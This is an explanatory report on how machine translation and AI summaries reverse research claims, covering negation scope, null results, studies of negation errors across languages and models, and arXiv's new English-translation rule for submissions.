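# Meaning-Reversing Errors in Machine Translation and AI Summaries of Research

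## What it means for a research claim to be reversed

A meaning-reversing error is a mistake in translating, summarizing or paraphrasing a text that makes the new version state the opposite of the original. Suppose a clinical trial's abstract states, "The drug did not reduce mortality in patients with severe disease", and a translation program omits the negation, producing "The drug reduced mortality in patients with severe disease." The translation is grammatical, names the correct drug, outcome and patients, and resembles sentences in many real abstracts. A doctor who reads only the translation will think the trial supported the treatment when it did not.

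Researchers increasingly read papers through *literature tools*, software that finds, translates or summarizes papers or answers questions about them. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text, now do most of the translating and summarizing. Human translators and journalists also reverse findings. Well before LLMs existed, linguists and statisticians had described most of the ways this happens.

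### Polarity, cue and scope

The *polarity* of a statement is whether it affirms or denies something. The trial sentence has negative polarity. Its *negation cue*, the word or affix that expresses the denial, is "not". Its *negation scope* is the part of the sentence the denial applies to. *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024) describes this as the part whose truth value the cue reverses. Here that part is the reduction of mortality in severely ill patients. If the sentence continued "but it shortened hospital stays", those words would be outside the scope.

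*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) divides negation cues into free-standing words such as "no" and "not", affixes such as "un-" and "-less", and words that are negative by their own meaning, such as "fail", "lack" and "exclude". "The drug failed to reduce mortality" therefore denies the same thing as the trial sentence, without using "not". Cues also vary between languages. German uses a separate word (*nicht*), Lithuanian a prefix (*ne-*) and Finnish a special auxiliary verb (*ei*), according to *It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020). The same paper gives a Spanish sentence that literally means a thief "was not worried until the police arrived", but can be correctly translated as "only worried when the police arrived". Comparing the number of negations in the source and the translation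 is therefore a poor test of whether the meaning has been kept.

Scope is harder to determine than the cue, and even the people who mark it by hand to train software follow different rules. In the biomedical sentence "It had no effect on IL-10 secretion" (IL-10 is an immune signalling protein), *Scope resolution of predicted negation cues* (2021) marks everything from "no" onwards and leaves out the subject. The scheme described in *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021) includes the subject and leaves out the cue.

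Linguists also identify a *focus* within the scope, the part the writer means to deny. The focus of the trial sentence is ambiguous. If it is "mortality", the drug may have improved something else. If it is "severe disease", the drug may have saved patients with milder illness. Written English doesn't show the stress that would mark the focus in speech, but a translator into German may still have to choose a focus, because the correct position of *nicht* depends on it. Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) note this in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, citing earlier work.

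### Ways a claim can come out reversed

| What goes wrong | The paper | The output |
|---|---|---|
| Negation dropped (or added) | The drug did not reduce mortality in patients with severe disease. | The drug reduced mortality in patients with severe disease. |
| Wrong scope | The drug reduced relapses but not deaths. | The drug reduced deaths but not relapses. |
| Antonym swap | Blood pressure increased after treatment. | Blood pressure decreased after treatment. |
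| Reversed comparison | Patients lived longer after surgery than after chemotherapy. | Patients lived longer after chemotherapy than after surgery. |
| Swapped roles | Protein A inhibits protein B. | Protein B inhibits protein A. |
| Mishandled double negative | The data do not exclude a benefit. | The data exclude a benefit. |
| Null result turned into proof of no effect | We found no significant difference in mortality. | The drug has no effect on mortality. |
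| Null result turned into a positive finding | Mortality was lower with the drug, but not significantly. | The drug lowered mortality. |

Dropping a negation is a special case of *under-translation*, which means leaving part of the source text out. Hossain and colleagues found a real one in the output of the best Turkish-to-English system at a 2018 translation competition. The source advised people not to run for public office if they could not take heat from voters; the system told such people "you're a candidate for state duty". Very little has to go missing. German *kein Effekt* means "no effect" and *ein Effekt* means "an effect", and Tang and colleagues list the replacement of *kein* by *ein* among the standard ways to reverse a German sentence on purpose when testing a translation system. (The next section takes up how often systems do it by accident.)

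A translation or summary can also keep a negation but apply it to the wrong words. Some of these errors start from ambiguous source sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) discusses "She didn't marry him because he's poor", which can mean either that his poverty stopped her from marrying him or that she married him for some other reason. Similarly, "Mortality did not fall because of the drug" can mean either that the drug kept mortality from falling or that mortality fell for some other reason. English "not X and Y" can mean "neither" or "not both", but Hossain and colleagues report that the equivalent in Hungarian, Russian and Italian can only mean "neither". If an English author writes that a drug did not reduce pain and swelling, meaning that it reduced at most one of them, a word-for-word Russian translation may mean that it reduced neither.

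Antonym swaps leave every "not" in place, so a check that looks only for negation words will miss them. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) illustrate one kind of summary error with a sentence in which the US drug regulator "rejected" an Ebola vaccine that it had approved in the source. To train error detectors, *AMRFact* (2023) creates such errors by adding or removing a negation or by substituting an antonym, and treats both as one type. This grouping is reasonable if we consider only the reader's false belief.

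The two routes differ logically, though. "Blood pressure increased" and "blood pressure did not increase" are *contradictories*, meaning that exactly one of them is true. "Increased" and "decreased" are *contraries*, meaning that they cannot both be true but are both false if the pressure stayed the same. Changing "did not increase" to "decreased" in a summary therefore makes the claim stronger than the one in the paper.

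When a comparison is reversed or roles are swapped, every word may be correct but in the wrong arrangement. Languages that mark who did what with case endings or particles can put the words in several orders, so a system that relies on word order can make these errors.

Double negatives seldom cancel out exactly. "Not uncommon" is weaker than "common", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Summarizing "side effects were not uncommon" as "side effects were common" overstates the finding somewhat, while summarizing it as "side effects were uncommon" reverses it. Legal and scientific writing also combines more than two negatives. Hossain and colleagues cite a Lithuanian news story in which the lawyer for a dead biker's family asked for a not-guilty verdict to be reversed. The machine translation had the lawyer asking for "the conviction to be lifted", which is the opposite request.

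### Null results

A *null result* is a study outcome in which the researchers found no statistically reliable effect. By convention, this usually means a p-value above 0.05. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. A null result does not by itself show that there is no effect, because a study can miss a real one. A study's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) explains that a study with 80% power misses such an effect one time in five, and studies with lower power miss it more often.

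*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared a drug with an injection procedure for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which left them a 5% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval (the range of differences compatible with the data) included gaps of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate. The paper also describes 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five were statistically significant individually, but the pooled results of all 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

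Showing that an effect is absent takes a different analysis. In an equivalence test, the researcher first fixes a margin Δ below which an effect would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. A Bayes factor instead compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | some effect)

A Bayes factor well above 1 supports "no effect", and one near 1 means the data do not help decide whether there is an effect. Pawel and colleagues applied equivalence tests and Bayes factors to 15 findings that a large replication project in cancer biology had treated as null. With a generous margin, the original study and its replication both established equivalence in only four cases. One case met a Bayes factor threshold of 3. For most of these findings, the data would not have supported the statement "there is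 no effect".

People often take "the trial did not show that the drug works" to mean "the trial showed that the drug does not work". Ordinary language encourages this mistake. "I don't think it will rain" normally means "I think it won't", because the listener assumes that the speaker has made up their mind. Readers can misread a trial in the same way if they assume that trials settle questions. In 2023, commentators made a similar mistake about a review by Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review examined trials that promoted mask-wearing against respiratory viruses, and its results were inconclusive. In the community trial that carried the most weight, only 42.3% of the people encouraged to wear masks did so. Commentators reported that "masks don't work". Cochrane's editor-in-chief called this "inaccurate and misleading" in *Statement on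 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023), and apologized for wording in the review's summary that had left room for the mistake.

Often the original paper already states a non-significant result as a finding of no effect. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 63 interpretations of null results in abstracts and classed 18 as outright claims of no effect, such as "Partial rewarding does not improve training efficacy". The trial sentence about the drug has the same fault, because "did not reduce mortality" could describe either a large trial that ruled out any worthwhile benefit or a small one that could not have detected it. A translator cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

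The categories that software uses to label findings can confuse a lack of evidence with a lack of effect. *MS2* (DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) used a model to label findings in medical reviews as "increases", "decreases" or "no_change". One review stated that the effect of oral vitamin B12 in patients with severe neurological symptoms had "not yet been adequately documented", and the model labelled it "no_change". *SciRIFF* (2024), a resource for training language models on scientific papers, calls its middle category "no significant difference", which is safer because it describes what a trial found rather than what the treatment does.

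### Inverted and distorted claims

An *inverted claim* is one whose translation, summary or paraphrase asserts the opposite of the source. The output has to give the opposite answer to the question that the source answered, so a wrong date does not count, even though it is incompatible with the right one. A *distorted claim* is broader, stronger, weaker or vaguer than the original without being its opposite. Cutting "in patients with severe disease" from the trial sentence produces an overgeneralization, a common type of distorted claim that a later section covers in detail.

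Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) give a fuller example in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*. A paper found a correlation between fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight and unhealthy dieting. The news version said that parents who talk to their kids about weight could cause eating disorders. This extends the claim from fathers to parents and turns a correlation into a cause, while "could" makes the claim less certain than the original, but the direction of the finding stays the same.

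Published error categories seldom separate reversed claims from distorted ones. Wührl and colleagues count an "increase in causal claim strength" both when a reported correlation becomes a cause, which is a distortion, and when a paper's explicit statement of *no* relation becomes a cause, which is a reversal. Pagnoni and colleagues likewise use one category for any verb or relation that does not match the source, whether it means the opposite or something else. A single rate for either category is therefore weak evidence of how often claims are reversed.

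Reversal has to be judged separately for each claim, because one paper can report different results for different outcomes. In a trial cited by *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), infliximab made no significant difference to period pain compared with a placebo, but patients given infliximab took significantly more painkillers. A summary could report one of these results correctly and reverse the other.

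Null results are the main borderline case. Reporting one as a positive finding is an inversion, but reporting one as proof of no effect can be an inversion or a distortion, depending on whether the claim is about the world or the evidence. "The trial found no significant difference" and "the drug has no effect" can both be true, so as a statement about the drug, the second is a distortion that only strengthens the first. But if the paper says that its data cannot rule out a benefit and the summary says that they do, the summary has inverted the paper's claim about its evidence. Commentators inverted the mask review in this way, crediting it with a firm conclusion when it said that the trials' weaknesses prevented firm conclusions.

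### The path of a paper through a literature tool

A literature tool may take a trial published in Japanese, translate it into English, condense the translation into a summary, and store one or both in a search index. When a user asks a question, the tool retrieves the passages that seem to match, and an LLM writes an answer from them. The order of these steps varies, and some tools translate only at the end.

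The usual standard for each step is *faithfulness*, the degree to which the source text supports everything in a summary or translation. When steps are chained, the source for each one is the output of the previous step. If a paper reports that a drug did not reduce mortality and the translation drops the "not", a summary stating that the drug reduced mortality is faithful to the translation but reverses the paper's finding. Comparing the summary with the translation will not reveal the error, because the two agree.

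A search index can cause errors without changing any text. Many search systems represent texts as points in a numerical space and look for points near the user's question. Petcu and colleagues observe that two statements differing only in a negation are close in content but convey opposite information. A search for drugs that do not reduce mortality may therefore return papers about drugs that do.

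An LLM writes a translation or summary one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Given the source S and the words written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, picks one, and repeats. The probability of a whole output T is the product of these steps:

P(T | S) = P(t₁ | S) × P(t₂ | S, t₁) × P(t₃ | S, t₁, t₂) × …

After "The drug", both "did" and "reduced" are natural continuations. If the model generates "reduced", then "mortality in patients with severe disease" fits as well as it would after "did not reduce". This basic procedure has no step that compares the finished sentence with the source.

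Fluency comes from having learned which words tend to follow which, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Pagnoni and colleagues have a category for summary sentences so ungrammatical that they mean nothing, and a reader who sees one at least knows to go back to the original. The reversed trial sentence gives no reason to go back, and a reader who knows no Japanese could not check it against the original.

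## How machine translation drops or flips a negation

A translation model drops a negation when it assigns a higher probability to a sentence without the negation than to the correct one. Most sentences in ordinary text are affirmative, so if the source signals the negation only weakly, the model tends to produce an affirmative sentence.

### Why the affirmative version can come out ahead

Tang and colleagues measured this tendency by having trained models score a correct human translation and a copy with one negation added or removed. The English-to-Chinese model gave the correct translation the higher probability in 99.0% of cases when the copy had an added negation, but in only 92.1% when the copy had one removed. It was therefore wrong about eight times as often when the negation was missing. English-to-German models showed the same imbalance.

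Ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to correct this. The model learns by predicting the words of human translations, and "not" may be one word among twenty. Leaving it out still gets the other nineteen right, so the mistake costs little in training even though it reverses the sentence. (Automatic quality scores have a similar weakness, which a later section covers.)

Human translators also remove negations on purpose. A Chinese phrase that literally means "not spare expense" can correctly become an English phrase about spending freely, with no negation. Tang and colleagues estimated how often this happens by searching 24.7 million Chinese-English sentence pairs for a short list of negation words. In 17.4% of the pairs, only one side contained a listed word, nearly always the Chinese side. By this count, a Chinese negation was more likely to have no English counterpart than to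 have one. A model trained on such pairs gets inconsistent evidence about whether a Chinese negation needs an English one.

The 17.4% figure is rough and probably too high. Tang and colleagues checked 100 pairs by hand and found that the search had misclassified 30. It missed English words with negative prefixes, such as "unknown", and it counted the Chinese name for South Africa as a negation because one of its characters can mean "not". Both mistakes make matched pairs look mismatched. It is also only a hypothesis that mismatched pairs cause models to drop negations. Confirming it would require retraining a model on cleaned data and counting its errors again.

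Idioms cause some of the losses. Models process text in chunks, and a chunk can combine a negation with the words around it. One model dropped the "no" from a four-character Chinese idiom that literally means "groaning with no illness". When Tang and colleagues split the idiom into separate characters, the "no" appeared in the translation. A phrase meaning "not tall, not short" still lost its second "not" after the same split.

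A translation model can drop a negation even when information about it reaches the part of the model that writes the translation. Tang and colleagues found this by tracing *attention*, the mechanism that passes information between words inside the model. Almost as much information flowed from the negations that the model dropped as from those it translated, and the amount barely correlated with whether the model translated the negation. Monitoring attention therefore would not have revealed the errors.

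The way a language marks negation matters too. Turkish puts it in the middle of the verb. In *unutmadım*, "I have not forgotten", the negation is the *-ma-* between the stem and the tense ending, and its form changes with the sounds and endings around it. The Finnish negative verb varies only with the person and number of the subject, so it is easy to spot. Hossain and colleagues read English translations of negated sentences from five languages, produced by systems from 2018 and 2019, and marked those with a glaring error in the negation:

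| Source language | How it usually negates a clause | Negated sentences | With a negation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Affix inside the verb | 460 | 17.2% |
| Lithuanian | Prefix on the verb | 164 | 11.0% |
| Russian | Separate word | 218 | 8.3% |
| German | Separate word | 281 | 7.5% |
| Finnish | Negative auxiliary verb | 185 | 2.7% |

The two languages that use affixes have the highest error rates, but five languages are too few to prove that affixes are the cause, and the Turkish systems were weak in general. The form of the negation also mattered within a language. Only one of 46 German sentences with *kein* ("no") led to a negation error, while *nicht* ("not") attached to a verb caused the most errors.

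### What the older systems got wrong

Hossain and colleagues sorted the errors into four types. The system can omit the negation, or it can reverse the meaning in a subtler way, as in the Turkish and Lithuanian examples in the previous section. It can attach the negation to the wrong part of the sentence, as when the Finnish for "The reason is not the Last Judgment" became "The last judgment is not the reason". It can also keep the negation but mistranslate what it negates, as when a German sentence denying an exchange of personal data was translated as denying an exchange of personnel.

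Only some of these errors reverse a claim. In the German error, the polarity is unchanged but the topic is wrong. Hossain and colleagues also report that the system's output rarely contradicted the human translation outright, so even the 17.2% for Turkish consists mostly of other negation errors.

The same paper compared the overall quality of translations with and without negation, using material from the 2018 and 2019 competitions of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The material covered 17 translation directions between English and ten other languages. Human raters had scored each translation from 0 to 100, and the organizers had adjusted for differences between raters by rescaling the scores so that zero was a rater's average and one unit was a standard deviation. The best Turkish-to-English system scored 69% lower on negated sentences than on all sentences. The drop was 66%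 for English to Turkish and 60% for Lithuanian to English. In other directions negated sentences scored higher, by 46% for Finnish to English in 2018 and 21% for Kazakh to English.

These percentages can mislead because zero on this scale only means "average", so a small change in a score near zero can be a large percentage. The 69% drop for Turkish to English was a fall from 0.045 to 0.014, or about 0.03 standard deviations. The 66% drop for English to Turkish was a fall from 0.277 to 0.094, about six times as large. The ratings also cover the whole sentence, so a low score might reflect a fault unrelated to the negation. Sentence length does not seem to explain the pattern, which held when Hossain and colleagues used only sentences of about average length.

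A translation system's overall quality was an unreliable guide to how well it translated negation. Among 13 Russian-to-English systems in 2019, the one ranked sixth overall came last on negated sentences.

Tang and colleagues instead examined each negation by hand, in the output of models they trained themselves. They counted a translation as correct if it expressed the negation properly, whether or not it used a negation word. Accuracy was 95.7% from English to German, 94.8% from German to English, 93.4% from English to Chinese and 91.7% from Chinese to English. In three of the four directions, the main error was under-translation, where the model dropped the negation. For example, a Chinese sentence beginning with "unfortunately", literally "not fortunate", came out as "fortunately, Murillo knew that". The exception was German to English, where the model dropped no negations but more often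 mistranslated the thing being negated.

Negations attached to the wrong words made up less than 1% of cases in every translation direction. This had been the most common negation error in the statistical systems that came before neural networks. Neural models produce more natural word order, but they also make omissions, which are harder to notice.

Some of the remaining errors kept the negation but still reversed the meaning. For example, the model translated "spare no expense" into Chinese as "not spend money to buy", which gives the opposite instruction. The Chinese test material came from Sherlock Holmes stories, which have more idioms and dialogue than a clinical trial report, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to research papers in either direction.

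### Polarity in newer language models

General-purpose LLMs have since taken over much of the work of such specialized systems. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The models are small by current standards, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

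The researchers built two sets of sentences. One has short pairs that differ only in a negation, such as "She is at the store" and "She is not at the store". The other has 216 longer sentences adapted from a multilingual test collection. For each, an LLM wrote a version with the opposite polarity in all four languages, and another checked that each version was natural and changed nothing else. An item stayed in the set only if it passed in every language.

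On the 216 longer sentences, every model preserved the polarity of the main clause (whether it was affirmative or negative) in at least 97% of translations from English and at least 93% of translations into English. The models did slightly worse on negated sentences than on affirmative ones. The failures include translations that were ambiguous or left out the main clause, so the rates of actual reversal must be below 3% and 7%, respectively. Still, at a 7% failure rate, a paper with 40 negated sentences would have about three failures.

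Translation of negation has probably improved a little since Tang and colleagues' study, but the two tests measure different things. Tang and colleagues counted a translation as correct only if the negation, the thing negated and the scope were all right, and they included idioms. Nguyen and colleagues checked only whether the main clause was affirmative or negative, in sentences they had screened for clarity. The improvement in newer models may therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between the two sets of figures suggests.

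The measurement is also limited because an LLM did the judging. In a related task, comparing pairs of translations, human evaluators agreed with the LLM 93.7% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were cases that the LLM accepted and the humans did not. With that error rate, the measurement can show that failures are uncommon, but it is too imprecise to reliably distinguish a 3% failure rate from a 5% one.

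### Why searching for "not" overcounts failures

For the short sentences, Nguyen and colleagues used a simpler check, a program that looks for each language's standard negation words. The results were nearly perfect except for negated Chinese sentences translated into English. For these, the six models together appeared to fail on 49 of 600 sentences (8%) in one part of the data.

The researchers then read the 49 translations. In 44 of them, the model had expressed the negation with a prefix or an antonym, such as "unclear" for "not clear", "dissatisfied" for "not satisfied" or "rarely" for "not often". The program had marked these as affirmative because it looked only for separate words such as "not". That leaves at most five real failures, under 1% of the sentences.

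The same weakness inflated the mismatch count in the Chinese-English training data. It can also hide errors, because in a sentence with several clauses, a program of this kind will accept any translation that contains a "not", even if the "not" is in the wrong clause. Published error rates that rely on counting negation words should therefore come with a sample that someone has read.

### Flipping the polarity from inside the model

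Nguyen and colleagues also studied how the models represent negation. They were able to reverse the meaning of a translation by changing a model's internal state without changing the source text.

As an LLM reads a sentence, each layer of the network holds a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Call this list h. The researchers took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in negation, recorded h at the same position in both members of each pair, and averaged the differences:

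d = average of (h in the negated sentence − h in the affirmative sentence)

Everything the two sentences share, such as topic, tense and vocabulary, mostly cancels out. The list d is then a direction in the model's internal space that points from "affirmative" to "negated". During translation, the researchers replaced h with

h′ = h + αd

at one layer, for the words of the source sentence. A positive α should add a negation to the translation, and a negative α should remove one.

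Adding the direction turned 60% to 99% of affirmative sentences into negated translations, depending on the model and language, and subtracting it turned 74% to 100% of negated sentences into affirmative ones. A translation counted as a success only if it also stayed in the right language and kept the rest of the content.

A direction calculated from English sentences also worked on the other languages. It added negations in 48% to 100% of cases and removed them in 77% to 99%, although French splits its negation into two words and Vietnamese uses a single particle. For three of the models, the researchers also tried the English direction on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which they had not used to find it, and it flipped the polarity of at least 85% of sentences. These results are good evidence that the models represent polarity in a largely shared form, instead of storing separate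 rules for "not", *ne ... pas* and *không*.

The representation also covers more than the standard negation words. The models had translated 44 Chinese sentences with antonyms or prefixes, and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning of 30 of those translations. In one, "unwilling to participate" became "want to participate".

To check whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect, the researchers added random directions. These never inserted a negation, but they removed one in up to 8% of cases. Tang and colleagues found a similar imbalance, with negations easier to lose than to gain, when their models scored altered translations.

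None of this explains why a model drops a particular negation in ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment only on sentences that the model had already translated with the correct polarity. They showed that the translation depends on an internal representation of polarity, but did not examine that representation when the model made a mistake by itself.

### An audit of larger models on Buddhist scripture

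The most detailed counts for larger commercial models come from translations of Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Several scholars have independently translated these scriptures into English. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had four flagship models translate 1,700 Pali passages in May 2026: xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models translated the passages without the surrounding text and with explicit reasoning switched off or set to a minimum.

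Checking all 6,800 translations by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used a measure they call *drift* to pick out suspicious ones. They converted each translation into an embedding, a point in the kind of numerical space that search systems use. For each passage they averaged the embeddings of three human translations to get a central point c. The drift of a machine translation t is its distance from that point, divided by the average distance of the three human translations r₁, r₂ and r₃:

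drift = ‖t − c‖ / average of ‖r₁ − c‖, ‖r₂ − c‖ and ‖r₃ − c‖

A drift of 1 means the machine translation is about as far from the centre as a typical human translation. Dividing by the human distances accounts for translators disagreeing more about some passages than others.

The researchers sent the 1,203 translations with a drift above 1.5 to three LLM judges from other companies. They recorded a major error when at least two judges found a mistake that would seriously mislead a reader. Major errors occurred in 7.9% of translations with a drift between 1.5 and 2, 13.6% of those between 2 and 3, and 51.6% of those above 3. High drift did not always mean a mistake, since one terse but accurate rendering of a verse had a drift of 4.67.

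Of the 169 major errors, 52 were omissions, 35 were mistranslated doctrinal terms, 22 confused who did what to whom, 20 were additions and 18 reversed or distorted the polarity. The remaining errors fell into smaller categories. Most of the polarity errors came from one model:

| | Translations | Sent to the judges | Major errors | Polarity errors | Role errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 1,700 | 420 | 116 | 13 | 10 |
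| The other three models together | 5,100 | 783 | 53 | 5 | 12 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made six of the 12 role errors in the bottom row, more than any other kind of major error it made. Excluding Grok 4.3, the judges found more than twice as many swapped roles as polarity errors. A reader who checks only that every "not" was kept would miss most of the serious reversals in this sample.

In one passage, the daughters of Māra, a tempter in Buddhist stories, promise to capture the Buddha and bring him under their father's control. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 had them tell their father "we will bind you". In another, a speaker says that when angry he does not advertise his own virtues. The same two models kept the negation but turned the virtues into vices, writing that he does not praise "unworthy" or "unrighteous" things.

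The models seldom failed on the same passages. Of the 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had one in only one model's translation. But the judges never saw many of the other translations of those passages, because their drift was low, so some of them may also be wrong.

The 18 polarity errors amount to about 0.3% of all 6,800 translations, but this is a minimum. One researcher, who has formal training in Pali, checked 200 translations with drift below 1.5 and found three major errors. If that 1.5% error rate held for all the translations the judges did not see, they would contain around 80 more major errors. The sample is small, so the true number could be several times lower or higher.

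Drift is also poorly suited to finding reversals. Embeddings tend to place sentences that differ only in a negation close together, so a translation that is perfect except for a missing "not" could have low drift and never reach the judges. The audit is better at finding garbled or incomplete translations than at finding fluent ones with the opposite meaning. On a test sample, the panel of judges also missed a third of the major errors that the human checker had identified.

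### What the tests leave out

Nguyen and colleagues had to exclude many kinds of negation to get clean measurements. Their short English sentences negate only with "not". They left "never" and "nothing" out of the longer set, and they list negative prefixes and verbs such as "fail" and "lack" as future work. They removed sentences built on verbs like "think" and "seem", such as "I don't think it will rain", and sentences whose negation might have a different scope in another language. These choices make sense for studying how a model represents negation, but they also mean that the high scores apply to the easiest cases and that several of the reversals in the previous section's table remain untested.

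Tang and colleagues checked the scope of each negation (which words it applied to) and seldom found an error. But their models and texts are old, and they reported no separate results for ambiguous sentences such as "Mortality did not fall because of the drug".

**Double negatives.** None of the studies above gives an accuracy for sentences like "The data do not exclude a benefit". *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a planned test, with no results yet, for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia. Its negation category is meant to include double negatives ("I never said I wouldn't go") and sentences where the scope of the negation matters ("Not everyone came").

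*Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, by Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025), is the closest recent test of how machine translation handles negated comparisons. It scored ten leading systems on 465 difficult items in 13 categories, including idioms, verb tense and ellipsis. Negation is not one of the categories, although some items contain it. One item describes a woman whose expertise "was not as extensive as her employer had hoped", and the paper gives two acceptable Russian translations. In another, "it was not war" that ravaged East Asian economies in 1997, and the paper criticizes a translation for its clumsy structure, not for a change of meaning. The systems passed between 84% and 93% of the items overall. Since a translation could fail for being unnatural, these scores give little indication of how often one reversed a comparison.

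*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines exam-style questions that the commercial service DeepL translated into European languages. In a Danish version, a question about a shorter stopping distance became one about a shorter stopping time. This error kept the direction of the comparison but changed what was being compared. Translation errors of all kinds were associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points in the accuracy of the models answering the questions.

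A more recent study of Pali translation, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), instructs its judges to look for reversed polarity and wrong roles. It groups both with omissions, unsupported additions and mistranslated doctrinal terms in a single category of major error, so the total for that category cannot show how many claims were reversed.

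**Long technical sentences.** The longer sentences in Nguyen and colleagues' test had at most 30 words in English, and Tang and colleagues gave their models one sentence at a time. The Pali passages are often longer, but they are scripture. A trial report might say, "Neither dose reduced mortality more than placebo, except in patients who had not previously received steroids." This sentence has a negation covering two doses, a comparison, an exception that reverses the finding for some patients, and a second negation that identifies those patients. A model could keep the polarity of the main clause, and so pass Nguyen and colleagues' test, but drop the "not" before "previously" and attribute the benefit to the wrong patients.

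## What happens when whole research papers are translated by machine

arXiv, a server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, now accepts machine translations of whole papers. Since 11 February 2026, it has required a full English translation with every new paper submitted in another language. Previously, an English abstract was enough.

### The new language rules

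arXiv accepts automated translations "as long as their content is faithful to the original paper", according to Slator, a news site about the translation industry. Authors have to judge this for themselves, because arXiv introduced the rule partly to deal with papers that its moderators can't read.

Physics Today (2026) reported the reasons for the change. About 300 volunteers check that arXiv submissions are genuine scientific papers, and they have little time for each. Ralph Wijers, the astrophysicist who chairs arXiv's Editorial Advisory Council, spent about 30 seconds per paper when he was a moderator. arXiv also expects papers in English to reach more readers. Wijers said arXiv made the decision because submissions had grown and free translation software that he considers adequate had become available.

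The rule affects about 1% of submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, so 1% would be about 400 papers a month. Some non-English papers are influential. Physics Today mentions a 2005 algebraic geometry paper in French with 1,212 citations.

The announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within a few weeks, a record for arXiv. Many came from French mathematicians. Critics wrote that the policy treats other languages as second-class and makes it harder to take part in science, and that people read important papers whatever language they are in. Some offered to moderate papers in their own languages, and others said they might stop using arXiv.

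Several critics also asked why the moderators couldn't run the translation software themselves. Licia Verde, who chairs arXiv's Science Advisory Council, replied that authors should keep control over how they present their work. This is a good argument for reversed claims, because nobody is better placed than the author to notice that a translation states the opposite of the finding. But it only works if the author reads the English version closely and knows English well enough to spot a subtle error. Wijers assumes that leading scientists do. He also expects arXiv to revisit the rule in a couple of years, and thinks the site might translate papers on demand in five years or so, in which case authors would no longer see the translation before readers do.

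Wijers has advised authors to check machine translations, calling them "good but not good enough", according to Slashdot's summary of a report in *Nature*. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked LLM output to arXiv risk a year's suspension. But arXiv requires incontrovertible evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers, and a translation that has lost a "not" contains no evidence of that kind.

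SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists, has a stricter rule. Since 1 December 2025 it has accepted no papers in languages other than English, even those with an English title and abstract. Its help page, *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*, cites a sustained rise in submissions and problems with research integrity. An author who writes in Portuguese must translate the paper first, and SSRN's readers see only the translation. When an arXiv author submits both versions, a reader who knows both languages can at least compare them.

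Some translations are published without the author's involvement. Every night, ChinaXiv Translations collects new papers from the Chinese preprint server ChinaXiv and publishes English versions written by an LLM, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp. ChinaXiv Translations' *Help & FAQ* recommends checking important information against the Chinese original, which most of the site's intended readers can't do. It also recommends citing the original instead of the translation. Readers who see such a citation can't tell that the citing author read only a machine translation.

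### Testing translations with a quiz

Kleidermacher and Zou (2026), in *Science Across Languages*, measured how much of a paper's content survives translation. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, translate six English articles into 28 languages. The subjects ranged from archaeology to quantum optics. No human translations of these articles existed for comparison, so Kleidermacher and Zou tested each machine translation with a quiz:

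1. GPT-4o read the English article and wrote 50 multiple-choice questions about it, with an answer key. Each question had five possible answers and an "I don't know" option.
2. GPT-4o translated the questions into the target language.
3. In a separate session, GPT-4o read the translated article and answered the translated questions, with instructions not to guess.
4. The score was the percentage of answers that matched the key.

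A model might be able to answer questions about an article without reading the translation because it learned about the article during training. To rule this out, Kleidermacher and Zou used only articles for which the model answered "I don't know" to every question when tested without the article.

The average score was 95.9%. Language averages ranged from 91.7% for Tamil to 98.0% for Swedish, and no translation scored below 84%. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questions instead, the average was 95.1%, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o grading its own work. Translations by Google Translate scored 95.8%.

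### What a 4% shortfall can contain

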